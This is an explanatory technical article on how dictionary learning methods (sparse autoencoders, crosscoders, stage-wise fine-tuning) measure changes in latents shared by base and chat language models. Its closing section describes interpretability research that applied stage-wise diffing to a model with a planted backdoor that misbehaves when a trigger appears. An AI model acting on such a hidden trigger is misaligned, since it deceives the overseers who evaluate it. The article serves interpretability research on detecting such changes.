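# How chat tuning changes dictionary latents shared by base and chat models

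## What are dictionary latents, and when do two models share one?

Dictionary learning is a family of methods that break a neural network's internal activity into parts that a person can interpret. Each part is called a latent, or in many papers a feature. A latent has a rule for when it fires and a direction that it adds to the model's internal state when it does. In a language model, one latent may fire on percent signs and another on adverbs of frequency such as "often". The dictionary is the full set of latents that the method learns from a model, and it can contain thousands to millions of them.

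Developers build a chat model in two steps. Pretraining teaches a network to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) over an enormous body of text, producing a base model that continues whatever text it gets. Chat tuning then trains the base model to follow instructions and converse. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, describe the usual method as supervised fine-tuning on instruction-following data and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers that people prefer. A chat template, a set of fixed markers, separates the user's turns from the model's. Chat tuning typically takes far less compute than pretraining, so Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, expect the changes to be limited in scope and hope that comparing the two models will be easier than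 explaining either one from scratch.

In an early comparison of this kind, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, 2024) used one dictionary of a million latents for both Anthropic's chat model Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Almost all the latents that both models used had closely aligned directions in the two, but for a few thousand, the correlation between the directions was very low or even negative. The team suspected that the tuned model was using a concept from the base model "in a new way", though they had not looked into these latents in depth and presented the whole note as preliminary. The concept might come up more strongly, in other contexts, or with other effects on the output. Telling these possibilities apart requires knowing exactly what a latent is and what it takes for two models to have the same one.

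### Activations and superposition

The dictionaries in most of these comparisons describe the residual stream of a transformer, the network design behind current language models. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, define the stream as the sum of a token's original embedding (the vector that stands for it at the input) and the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear projection and adds its result back. At any layer and token, the model's state is one vector, its activation, with hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. The individual coordinates of this vector have no special meaning, because rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

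In a space of *n* dimensions, at most *n* directions can be perpendicular to each other, and a language model needs to represent many more concepts than that. But the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. Using them causes interference, which means that when one concept is active, others look slightly active too. If each concept is rare, two are seldom active at once, and the benefit of representing more concepts outweighs the interference.

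Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this trade in tiny networks that had to represent five synthetic features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones an axis each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. They left open how much of this carries over to real networks. Dictionary learning still uses superposition as a working assumption. It treats an activation as the sum of a few directions from a very large set and tries to identify those directions.

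### How a sparse autoencoder works

The standard tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It takes an activation $x$, computes a strength $f_j$ for every latent $j$, and rebuilds $x$ from the latents whose strength is above zero:

$$f_j(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_j \cdot x + b_j), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j$$

Here $e_j$ is the latent's encoder vector and $b_j$ its bias. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the latent fires only when $x$ points far enough along $e_j$. The decoder direction $d_j$ is what the latent contributes when it fires, and $c$ is a constant offset. Training adjusts all of these to minimise a loss with a reconstruction term and a sparsity term:

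$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j(x)\,\|d_j\|$$

The two terms pull against each other, since an SAE can rebuild $x$ more accurately by using more latents. Three sparsity rules recur in the literature, and Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, define them all:

- L1 is the penalty in the loss above, with $\lambda$ setting how much each unit of activation costs.
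- TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest strengths for each token.
- BatchTopK keeps the *n* × *k* largest strengths across a batch of *n* tokens, so one token may use a single latent and another more than eighty.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that L1 shrinks every positive strength toward zero. In a dictionary for two models, the same penalty can also shrink one model's direction for a latent to zero, which affects comparisons between the models.

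Even a very large dictionary misses a good deal of what is in a model's activations. Gao's team at OpenAI trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4. When they replaced the real activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Findings about latents do not cover the reconstruction error, which is the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reproduce.

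### Why not train one dictionary per model?

Two SAEs trained on the same model don't learn the same set of latents. So if we train one SAE on a base model and another on its chat model, then pair up the latents that match, we can't assume the unmatched ones reflect a difference between the models.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights. They found the best one-to-one pairing of latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors gave it the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. In Pythia 160M, a small open model, 42% of about 32,000 latents were shared, and in Llama 3 8B, 30% of 131,000 were. Many of the unshared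 latents had explanations that predicted well when they would fire. Because changing the seed alone can leave most latents unshared, a chat latent with no partner in the base dictionary is very weak evidence about chat tuning.

So researchers use a single dictionary for both models. There are three common ways to do this, and "shared" means something different in each.

### A base dictionary applied unchanged

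One can train an SAE on the base model and feed it the chat model's activations. A latent is shared, in this sense, if it still helps reconstruct them. *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a middle layer of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B. When the base SAE's reconstructions replaced the chat model's activations, the chat model's prediction loss was very close to its loss with reconstructions from an SAE trained on the chat model itself. The method failed on Gemma v1 2B, where the base and chat weights are unusually far apart. It also failed on extremely long activation vectors, which make up fewer than 1% of activations and occur mostly at special tokens such as the one that marks the start of a text. The paper leaves these vectors out of most of its tests.

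The encoder and decoder both stay fixed here, so a latent can change only in when it fires and how strongly. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), which tunes the already instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B IT on four narrow tasks, freezes the dictionary so that any change in a latent's output must come from the model and not from the SAE adapting. But a frozen dictionary can't show what kind of change occurred. Suppose tuning leaves a concept as strong as before but turns its direction by 60 degrees. An encoder vector along the old direction now picks up half the old value, because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5, so the latent looks weaker even though the concept has only changed direction. If the chat model stores a concept along a direction that has no latent of its own, the concept ends up in the reconstruction error or spread across latents that stand for something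 else.

A frozen dictionary works well for showing how tuning changes the contexts in which latents fire. For a given prompt, one can list the latents that fire in the chat model but not in the base model. Lindsey's team recommended this comparison for seeing how a tuned model uses old abstractions in new contexts, and Galichin's team builds on it to argue that tuning mainly changes when existing latents fire.

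### The crosscoder: one activation, two directions

A crosscoder is a dictionary trained on both models at once. The two models read the same text. At each token the encoder merges their activations into one strength per latent, and the decoder keeps a separate direction for each model:

$$f_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(e_j^{\text{base}} \cdot x^{\text{base}} + e_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot x^{\text{chat}} + b_j\right)$$

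$$\hat{x}^{\text{base}} = c^{\text{base}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{x}^{\text{chat}} = c^{\text{chat}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x^{\text{base}} - \hat{x}^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|x^{\text{chat}} - \hat{x}^{\text{chat}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

This is the original L1 form. The standard crosscoder in *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) averages the outputs of the two encoders and applies BatchTopK to the result. Training doesn't label latents as shared or exclusive in either form. Researchers classify each latent afterwards by comparing the lengths of its two decoder directions. Minder and colleagues score each latent from 0, where only the base direction has nonzero length, to 1, where only the chat direction does. They call latents between 0.4 and 0.6 shared, those from 0.9 up chat-only, and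 those up to 0.1 base-only.

A crosscoder latent counts as a single latent because it fires on the same data in both models. Its direction can differ between them, which is how Lindsey and colleagues could notice their few thousand odd cases. But at every token the same number $f_j$ multiplies both directions, so the size of the latent's contribution to the chat model is a fixed multiple of the size of its contribution to the base model, whether the text is a poem or a request for a bomb recipe. The latent therefore cannot be on in one model and off in the other, and it cannot become stronger in the chat model, relative to the base model, in only some contexts.

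If a concept fires in different contexts in the two models, the crosscoder has to represent it with something other than a single shared latent. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues tested this on synthetic data in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. They drew concepts from a common pool and varied how often each was active in both models at the same time. Concepts that were seldom active together came out as exclusive latents, in similar numbers for each model. For example, a base model may have a latent for an assistant refusing a request, while the tuned model has a similar one that also depends on context from the user's prompt. The crosscoder could then report one base-only latent and one chat-only latent, when a person would say that an old concept had changed its trigger. This risk is clear from the crosscoder's architecture, but the paper only suggests, and does not demonstrate,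 that it partly explains a pattern in real Claude models.

Minder's team found two other ways that training with an L1 penalty can produce a false chat-only latent. The penalty can push a latent's base direction to zero even though the concept is present in the base model, or the crosscoder can reconstruct the concept on the base side from other latents. BatchTopK greatly reduced both problems in their experiments on Gemma 2 2B. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) still describes the decoder-length rule as noisy, and says many supposedly model-specific latents correspond to shared concepts. A latent in the "exclusive" bands is therefore best treated as a candidate for a model-specific latent.

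*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much agreement joint selection creates by itself, though it studies four 1B-scale base models from different families, not a base and chat pair. Each model has its own encoder and its own latent strengths, but in half of the training steps a single model's encoder picks the active latents for all four. The paper compares this dictionary with an earlier shared one, SPARC. SPARC had a higher correlation between models than the new dictionary when all four encoders picked the latents together, but a lower one when each encoder picked alone. SPARC's reconstructions explained 63% of the variance in Gemma 3's activations under joint selection and 25% when Gemma 3's encoder worked by itself. In such cases, some of the apparent sharing comes from the selection rule, which makes the same latents fire in both models.

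### A base dictionary that keeps training

The last option is to start from the base dictionary and continue training it on the chat model's activations. Each latent keeps its index during this fine-tuning, so one can compare latent 5,000 before and after. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues turned this into a method for comparing models in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, using several rounds of retraining to separate the effect of new data from the effect of a new model. They tested it on models with planted backdoors, not on ordinary chat tuning.

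Fine-tuning a dictionary also takes little additional training, which is why people did it before anyone used it to compare models. Kissane's team needed 5 million tokens to turn their Mistral base SAE into a chat SAE about as good as one trained from scratch on 800 million. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes the same procedure for GPT-4o, pretraining an SAE on the base model and then fine-tuning it on chat-formatted conversations.

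This approach fixes only the starting point and the numbering of the latents. Encoder vectors and decoder directions can both move, so a latent can change both the contexts in which it activates and its direction. The common start avoids the seed problem that undermines comparisons between separately trained dictionaries. However, two latents count as "shared" because they descend from the same original latent, and they may no longer stand for the same concept. Movement also doesn't prove that the model's use of the concept has changed. Bricken's team give the example of the entire representation rotating during tuning, which would move every direction in the dictionary without necessarily reflecting an important difference. Retraining the dictionary may also move latents for reasons unrelated to changes in the model. The method only works for two checkpoints of one model, whereas a crosscoder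 can compare models with different architectures.

### Shared relative to a dictionary

In all three senses, whether two models share a latent depends on the dictionary, including its size, as well as on the models. Leask, Bussmann and Pearce (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones and found that some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAEs had missed something. They also trained SAEs on the decoder directions of other SAEs, and found that latents often decompose into combinations of latents from a smaller dictionary. A latent that seems unchanged in a small dictionary could therefore correspond to two in a larger one, one strengthened by chat tuning and the other weakened, and both descriptions would be correct.

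Chance is another reason, but it affects some latents more than others. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents each, and counted how often each latent reappeared under a new seed. On average, a latent had about a 75% chance of reappearing. This is much higher than the Llama figure, but the matching rule was looser (decoder directions only) and the dictionaries were smaller, and Paulo and Belrose had also found more overlap in smaller SAEs. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. The stable latents contributed most to reconstructing activations and predicting the next token. The unstable ones fired less often, mostly on surface patterns such as word fragments.

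Together, the unstable latents still spanned much the same subspace in every run, but each SAE divided it up differently. When comparing a base and a chat model, a change in a stable latent is therefore much better evidence that the models differ than a change in an unstable one, which may only reflect a different way of dividing the same subspace.

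## How can a shared latent change, and how is each change measured?

Chat tuning can strengthen a shared latent, weaken it, make it fire in different contexts, or rotate its direction. Each change has its own simple measure, but comparisons of base and chat models often use composite scores. These combine several changes into one number, so readers can't tell which ones happened.

A small example makes this concrete. Suppose activations have two dimensions and we look at four tokens. In the base model, a latent has the direction (1, 0) and fires with strengths (2, 2, 0, 0), so it is active on tokens 1 and 2 only. In the chat model it might be:

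- strengthened, with strengths (4, 4, 0, 0) and the same direction
- weakened, with strengths (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) and the same direction
- moved to other contexts, with strengths (0, 2, 2, 0) and the same direction
- rotated, with the old strengths (2, 2, 0, 0) and the direction (0.6, 0.8)

### Strength

The natural measure of strength is the latent's mean activation when it is active. Write $T_j^{\text{base}}$ and $T_j^{\text{chat}}$ for the sets of tokens on which latent $j$ fires in each model. Then

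$$\text{strength ratio}_j = \frac{\text{mean of } f_j^{\text{chat}}\,\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| \text{ over } T_j^{\text{chat}}}{\text{mean of } f_j^{\text{base}}\,\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| \text{ over } T_j^{\text{base}}}$$

The ratio is 2 for the strengthened latent, 0.25 for the weakened one, and 1 for the other two. The average must exclude tokens where the latent does not fire. If the latent started firing with strength 2 on all four tokens, its average over all tokens would double, even though it would be no stronger when it fired.

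The formula includes the length of the decoder direction because doubling a latent's activation and halving that length leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Galichin and colleagues rescale every decoder direction to length 1 after each training step, so the activation alone gives the strength. In a crosscoder, the two models share one activation, so the strength ratio equals the ratio of the two decoder lengths.

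If tuning makes all activations 30% longer, every latent looks 30% stronger. Galichin's team therefore normalizes each model's activations by their average squared length before comparing them.

Even then, strength and context are not fully separable, because a latent has a threshold. Suppose that at two tokens the base model's activations have projections of 3 and 1 on a latent's encoder vector, and the bias is −1.5. The latent fires with strength 1.5 at the first token and does not fire at the second. If tuning doubles both projections, the strengths become 4.5 and 0.5. The mean activation when active rises from 1.5 to 2.5, a factor of 1.67 rather than 2, and the latent now fires at both tokens. So a pure gain in strength can look partly like a change of context. In a TopK dictionary the threshold also depends on the other latents, so a latent can stop firing at a token only because others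 have grown.

### Contexts

To measure whether a latent fires in the same contexts, run both models on the same text and compare the two sets of tokens, dividing the size of their intersection by the size of their union:

$$\text{overlap}_j = \frac{|T_j^{\text{base}} \cap T_j^{\text{chat}}|}{|T_j^{\text{base}} \cup T_j^{\text{chat}}|}$$

The overlap is 1 if the latent fires on the same tokens in both models and 0 if no token makes it fire in both. The moved latent fires on tokens 1 and 2 in the base model and on tokens 2 and 3 in the chat model. Of these three tokens, only token 2 makes it fire in both models, so the overlap is 1/3.

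Galichin and colleagues apply the same formula to a different pair of sets: the latents active in the base model at a given token and those active in the chat model at the same token. The ratio measures how much the active set has changed at that token, but does not show which latents changed. It is also usually lower than the fraction of active latents the two models share. The paper's dictionaries keep 100 latents per token, so a ratio of 0.5 means that about 67 of the 100 are the same in both models, and a ratio of 0.1 means that about 18 are.

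An alternative is to count flips, which are tokens where a latent switches between active and inactive. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* takes the original model's activations on 500 tokens, shifts them by one standard deviation along a main direction of the change that tuning produced, and counts each latent's flips. This measures the effect of one component of the change rather than comparing the two models' latents directly. The flip rate also depends heavily on how often a latent fires. In the example, the moved latent flips on tokens 1 and 3, which is half of the tokens. If we add 996 tokens on which it never fires, the flip rate falls to 0.2%, while the overlap is still 1/3.

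Firing frequency is an even weaker measure of context. The moved latent fires on two of four tokens in both models, so its frequency hasn't changed. Frequency is more useful for comparing datasets within one model. For example, *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026) studied a version of Llama 3.1 8B tuned to answer questions about images, and looked for latents that fired more often on questions about spatial relations than on image questions in general.

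### Direction

The measure of rotation is the cosine similarity between the latent's two decoder directions:

$$\cos_j = \frac{d_j^{\text{base}} \cdot d_j^{\text{chat}}}{\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|\,\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|}$$

The rotated latent's base and chat decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees. A frozen dictionary can't provide this measure, since it has only one direction per latent. Naghashyar and colleagues compare decoder vectors rather than encoder vectors because they think the decoder direction reflects a latent's meaning more directly, while the encoder acts as a detector.

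In a large space, a cosine of 0.6 between a latent's old and new directions indicates a close relationship. Gemma 2 2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in it typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. With a cosine of 0.6, 36% of the new direction's squared length lies along the old one.

There is no agreed cut-off for counting a latent as rotated. Bricken and colleagues use a fixed cosine of 0.7, about 46 degrees, and require a latent to fall below it in two separate comparisons. Naghashyar's team instead take the quarter of latents with the lowest cosines. This is a reasonable way to find candidates for closer study, but it can't show how common rotation is, because it would select a quarter of the latents even if tuning had hardly rotated anything.

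Synthetic data, where the true rotation is known, provides some evidence that the cosine tracks real rotation. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues rotated shared concepts between the two models by a chosen amount, and larger rotations lowered the crosscoder's cosines more. They interpret a low cosine in real models as a sign that the two models use the same latent differently, but the cosine only shows that the latent's directions differ.

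The cosine between two decoder directions and the cosine between two activations measure different things. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* compares a model before and after tuning, and reports the cosine between its activations and the cosine between the corresponding lists of latent strengths. After tuning on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the cosine at a late layer was 0.960 for activations and 0.557 for latent strengths. Neither value is evidence that a decoder direction rotated, because the dictionary was frozen.

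Raw activations can remain very similar even when tuning completely changes which latents are active. Suppose every activation contains a constant part of length 10, which the dictionary stores in its offset. One latent fires with strength 2 before tuning, and a different one fires with strength 2 afterwards. If the constant part and the two latent directions are all perpendicular, the activations are (10, 2, 0) and (10, 0, 2), with a cosine of 0.96. The latent strengths are (2, 0) and (0, 2), with a cosine of 0.

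### Relative norm difference

The score from 0 to 1 that Minder and colleagues give each crosscoder latent is its relative norm difference:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\left(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|,\ \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|\right)}\right)$$

If the chat direction is $r$ times as long as the base direction, this simplifies to $1 - 1/(2r)$ when $r$ is at least 1, and to $r/2$ when $r$ is less than 1. The bands for "shared" (0.4 to 0.6) and "chat-only" (0.9 and above) therefore correspond to ranges of $r$. *Delta-Crosscoder* instead divides the length of the base direction by the sum of both lengths, so a score of 1 means base-only. The table reverses that score to make the two comparable.

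| Chat direction longer by a factor of | Score in Minder and colleagues | Score in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.25 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

The shared band in Minder's paper covers length differences of up to 1.25-fold, and the chat-only band starts at fivefold. A latent that chat tuning has doubled scores 0.75 and belongs to neither class. The weakened latent in the example, at a quarter of its old strength, scores 0.125 and falls just outside the base-only band. Latents that tuning has clearly strengthened or weakened, but not nearly removed from either model, lie mostly in the two gaps between the bands, where they are counted as neither shared nor model-specific.

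The shared band is so narrow that a difference in overall scale between the models can push an otherwise unchanged latent out of it. If all the chat model's directions were 30% longer, for example, such a latent would score 0.62. Minder's team found that activations in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B were longer overall, which moved the whole distribution of scores toward the chat side.

Bands from one paper also can't be applied to another without checking that both use the same formula. A score of 0.9 means a fivefold difference in Minder's paper and a ninefold difference on the reversed *Delta-Crosscoder* scale. At 0.95, the stricter cut-off that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues use for exclusive latents, the two formulas would give tenfold and nineteenfold differences.

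The score does not detect rotation. The rotated latent's two directions have equal length, so it scores 0.5, the same as an unchanged latent.

No single score measures the moved latent, because a crosscoder can't give one latent different firing patterns in the two models. In an appendix, Minder's team describes a case where the same direction is active on tokens 1 and 2 in the base model and on tokens 2 and 3 in the chat model. Ideally the crosscoder would learn three latents with that direction: a base-only one for token 1, a shared one for token 2 and a chat-only one for token 3. But it could also learn only two, a base-only latent for tokens 1 and 2 and a chat-only latent for tokens 2 and 3.

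The L1 penalty is 8 for both solutions. BatchTopK counts active latents instead, and at token 2 the three-latent solution uses one while the two-latent solution uses two. BatchTopK therefore favors the three-latent solution, which keeps the shared part visible, provided the dictionary has room for the extra latent. But even that solution splits off the lost and gained contexts, so Minder's team say their inability to distinguish new latents from old ones whose activation patterns have shifted is a significant limitation.

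### Latent Scaling

Minder's team developed a second score, Latent Scaling, to check whether supposedly chat-only latents are really absent from the base model. It takes a latent's activations and its chat direction as given, and asks by what factor to multiply them to reconstruct a model's activations as well as possible. For a model $m$, which can be the base or the chat model, the factor is

$$\beta_j^{m} = \underset{\beta}{\operatorname{argmin}} \sum_t \left\| \beta\, f_j(t)\, d_j - x^{m}(t) \right\|^2$$

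where $x^m(t)$ is the model's activation at token $t$. The sum is a quadratic function of $\beta$. Setting its derivative to zero gives the closed form

$$\beta_j^{m} = \frac{\sum_t f_j(t)\,\left(d_j \cdot x^{m}(t)\right)}{\|d_j\|^2 \sum_t f_j(t)^2}$$

The numerator is large when the model's activations point along the latent's direction on the tokens where the latent fires. The Latent Scaling ratio is then

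$$\nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models.

Minder and colleagues explain the factor with a simplified case. Let the latent's direction have length 1, let the latent be either on (1) or off (0), and let the concept be present in a model's activations with magnitude $\alpha$ or not at all. The closed form becomes

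$$\beta = \alpha \cdot P(\text{concept present} \mid \text{latent active})$$

so the factor is the magnitude of the concept multiplied by the probability that it is there when the latent fires.

In practice, other concepts also contribute to the numerator. Suppose a latent is entirely new in the chat model and fires with strength 2, but unrelated concepts add 0.5 along its direction in both models. Then $\beta^{\text{base}}$ is 0.25, $\beta^{\text{chat}}$ is 1.25, and the ratio is 0.2, even though the base model doesn't have the concept. A practical test therefore needs a cut-off above zero. The team divides by the chat factor because it contains the same kind of interference. They found that the ratio correlated strongly with how much the scaled latent improved the reconstruction in each model. They also compute separate versions of the ratio for the part of the base activations that the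 crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses, to diagnose errors that L1 crosscoders make with strengthened latents.

Latent Scaling doesn't require a crosscoder. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, also applied it to an SAE trained on the chat model alone. The latent's activations and direction then come from that SAE, and the ratio measures how much of the latent was already in the base model.

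In the example, the chat factor is 1 in every case because the latent fits the chat activations perfectly. The base factor is (4·2 + 4·2) / (4² + 4²) = 0.5 for the strengthened latent and (0·2 + 2·2 + 2·0) / (2² + 2²) = 0.5 for the moved latent. The table lists all the measures.

| Change in the chat model | Strength ratio | Overlap | Cosine | Relative norm difference | Latent Scaling ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
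| Strengthened to (4, 4, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Moved to (0, 2, 2, 0) | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | no single score | 0.5 |
| Rotated to (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Weakened to (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.125 | 4 |

### Why a composite score can't name the change

Doubling the latent and moving it both give a Latent Scaling ratio of 0.5. When the latent doubles, the concept is present in the base model on every token where the latent fires, but at half the magnitude. When the latent moves, the concept has its full magnitude in the base model but is present on only half of those tokens. Rotating the latent gives nearly the same ratio because only 60% of the old contribution lies along the new direction.

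Changes can also combine. If a latent doubles in strength and rotates to a cosine of 0.6, its ratio is 0.3. Dumas and colleagues label latents chat-only when the ratio is 0.3 or less, so this one would qualify even though the base model has the same concept on the same tokens. A latent that became 3.5 times as strong with no rotation would also qualify, but it would not be chat-only by decoder length, where the threshold is fivefold.

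The two changes can also cancel out. Suppose the latent moves to tokens 2 and 3 and drops to half its strength, so that it fires with (0, 1, 1, 0). The base factor is then (1·2 + 1·0) / (1² + 1²) = 1, and the ratio is the same as if nothing had changed.

The ratio also misses contexts that a latent loses, because the latent is fitted on the chat side. Tokens where the chat latent doesn't fire have $f_j = 0$ and drop out of both sums. If the latent stops firing on token 2 and fires with (2, 0, 0, 0), its ratio is 1, even though it has lost half its contexts. The ratio does detect gained contexts. If the latent starts firing on all four tokens, with (2, 2, 2, 2), the ratio is 0.5. Fitting the latent on the base side as well would reveal the losses.

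The factor also weights each token by the square of the latent's activation, so weak firing in many new contexts hardly affects it. The overlap counts every token where the latent is active equally, however weak the activation. Latent Scaling is therefore less sensitive than the overlap to noise near the threshold, but it could miss a latent that has begun to fire weakly on new kinds of text.

The score for the same change also depends on the dictionary. An SAE trained on the chat model keeps the moved latent as a single latent with a ratio of 0.5. If only one in ten of its tokens were new, the ratio would be 0.9 and the latent would look shared. A crosscoder that gives the new contexts their own latent would assign that latent a ratio of 0, since the base model has nothing along the direction at token 3. Dumas and colleagues similarly remark that an SAE trained on the chat model makes it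 hard to detect latents that the chat model reuses in new contexts, while a crosscoder learns chat-specific latents for them.

In this example, a dictionary trained on the difference between the two models' activations, which they also tried, would distinguish doubling from moving. The difference for the doubled latent is (2, 2, 0, 0) along the old direction, and a latent fitted to it has a ratio of 0.5. The difference for the moved latent is (−2, 0, 2, 0). Because latent activations can't be negative, the dictionary needs one latent for the gain and another, pointing in the opposite direction, for the loss. The gain latent has a ratio of 0.

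The relative norm difference and the Latent Scaling ratio, both composite scores, are still good for finding latents that differ a lot between the models. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found that the relative norm difference had correlations of 0.73 and 0.87 with the two versions of the Latent Scaling ratio. Determining how a latent differs also requires its strength ratio, overlap and cosine.

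### When is a latent repurposed?

Many papers say fine-tuning repurposes what the base model already has, but they don't all mean the same thing by that. Galichin and colleagues count a latent as repurposed if it activates in different contexts or with different intensities after fine-tuning. Naghashyar and colleagues use the word for latents that respond to image tokens and have decoder directions that rotated strongly. About 5% of all latents met both conditions.

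It seems better to call a latent "repurposed" only if it fires in new contexts or has new effects on what the model does next. A latent that gets stronger but keeps the same trigger and effects still has its old purpose. If greater strength counted, almost any measurable change to an existing latent would be repurposing, and saying that fine-tuning repurposes latents would mean little more than that fine-tuning changes the model.

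Rotation is harder to classify. A latent that points in a new direction may affect later layers differently, but its effect stays the same if the whole representation and the weights that read it have rotated together. A low cosine similarity between the latent's base and chat directions is therefore a reason to test for new effects, but it doesn't prove they exist.

A latent can also have new effects when none of these measures has changed, because they all describe activations at one layer, and tuning can alter how later layers respond to the same activations. The clearest example is in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025), although it studies reasoning training rather than chat tuning, and uses steering vectors rather than dictionary latents. The paper compares Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained to reason at length before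 answering. The reasoning version often backtracks, meaning that it drops a line of thought and tries another.

Ward's team ran both models on the same reasoning texts. For each model, they averaged the activations at tokens shortly before a backtracking step and subtracted the average over the texts in general. The two resulting directions were similar, with a cosine of about 0.74. Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model's activations increased backtracking about as much as adding the reasoning model's own direction. Neither direction made the base model backtrack at any strength they tried.

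This is good evidence for a new downstream effect, because the experiment varied the direction's strength directly and this made no difference in the base model. But the evidence comes from one pair of models. The team measured backtracking by counting words such as "wait" and "hmm", so they could have missed backtracking that the base model expressed with different words. The direction was also active across much of the text, including where no backtracking followed, and the team concluded that it was only one part of the mechanism.

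The same kind of test works for dictionary latents. *Delta-Crosscoder* uses each latent it selects to steer both the base and tuned models, to check whether the base model already had a capability it didn't normally express. If raising the latent to its chat-model strength produces the behavior in the base model, a change in the latent's strength or context is enough to explain what tuning did. If the behavior appears only in the chat model, tuning must have changed how later layers use the latent.

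## How does fine-tuning a dictionary in stages track latents?

Retraining a base model's dictionary on a chat model usually changes the text as well as the model, because the base dictionary was trained on web pages and the retraining uses conversations. If a latent then rotates, the cause could be either chat tuning or the change in text. Stage-wise fine-tuning, which Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic presented as preliminary work in 2024, changes the model and the text one at a time, in both orders.

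### Four stages and two paths

The method needs two versions of a model and two datasets. In the Anthropic experiments the tuned model had a planted backdoor: it behaved normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt, and then it misbehaved. Examples of the backdoored behavior made up 1% of the new data. The team trained one dictionary of 256,000 latents on the base model and retrained copies of it on the other combinations:

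- Stage S (start): base model, base data
- Stage D (data first): base model, new data
- Stage M (model first): tuned model, base data
- Stage F (final): tuned model, new data

The path S→D→F introduces the new data and then the tuned model, while S→M→F introduces them in the opposite order. Both paths end with the same model and data, but each produces its own final dictionary, so a full run yields five dictionaries.

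### Why a latent keeps its index

Retraining starts from the weights of the existing dictionary and adjusts them in small steps. Nothing in the process reorders the latents. If we leave out the sparsity penalty, a step of gradient descent changes the decoder direction of latent $j$ in proportion to

$$\sum_t f_j(t)\,\bigl(x(t) - \hat{x}(t)\bigr)$$

where the bracket is the reconstruction error at token $t$. Each latent therefore moves toward whatever the dictionary fails to rebuild on the tokens where that latent fires.

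Suppose a latent's encoder and decoder vectors are both (1, 0), and chat tuning changes the direction of its concept to (0.6, 0.8). A token where the concept has strength 2 now has the activation (1.2, 1.6). The old encoder gives a strength of 1.2, so the reconstruction is (1.2, 0) and the error is (0, 1.6). Fine-tuning the dictionary turns the decoder toward the second axis, and the latent keeps tracking the same concept at the same index.

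The same formula shows two ways tracking can fail. A latent that never fires on the new activations does not move, so a cosine of 1 can mean either that the latent is unchanged or that the data never activated it. If tuning the model rotates a concept's direction so far that the old latent no longer fires on it, another latent has to represent the concept, and the old index no longer identifies it.

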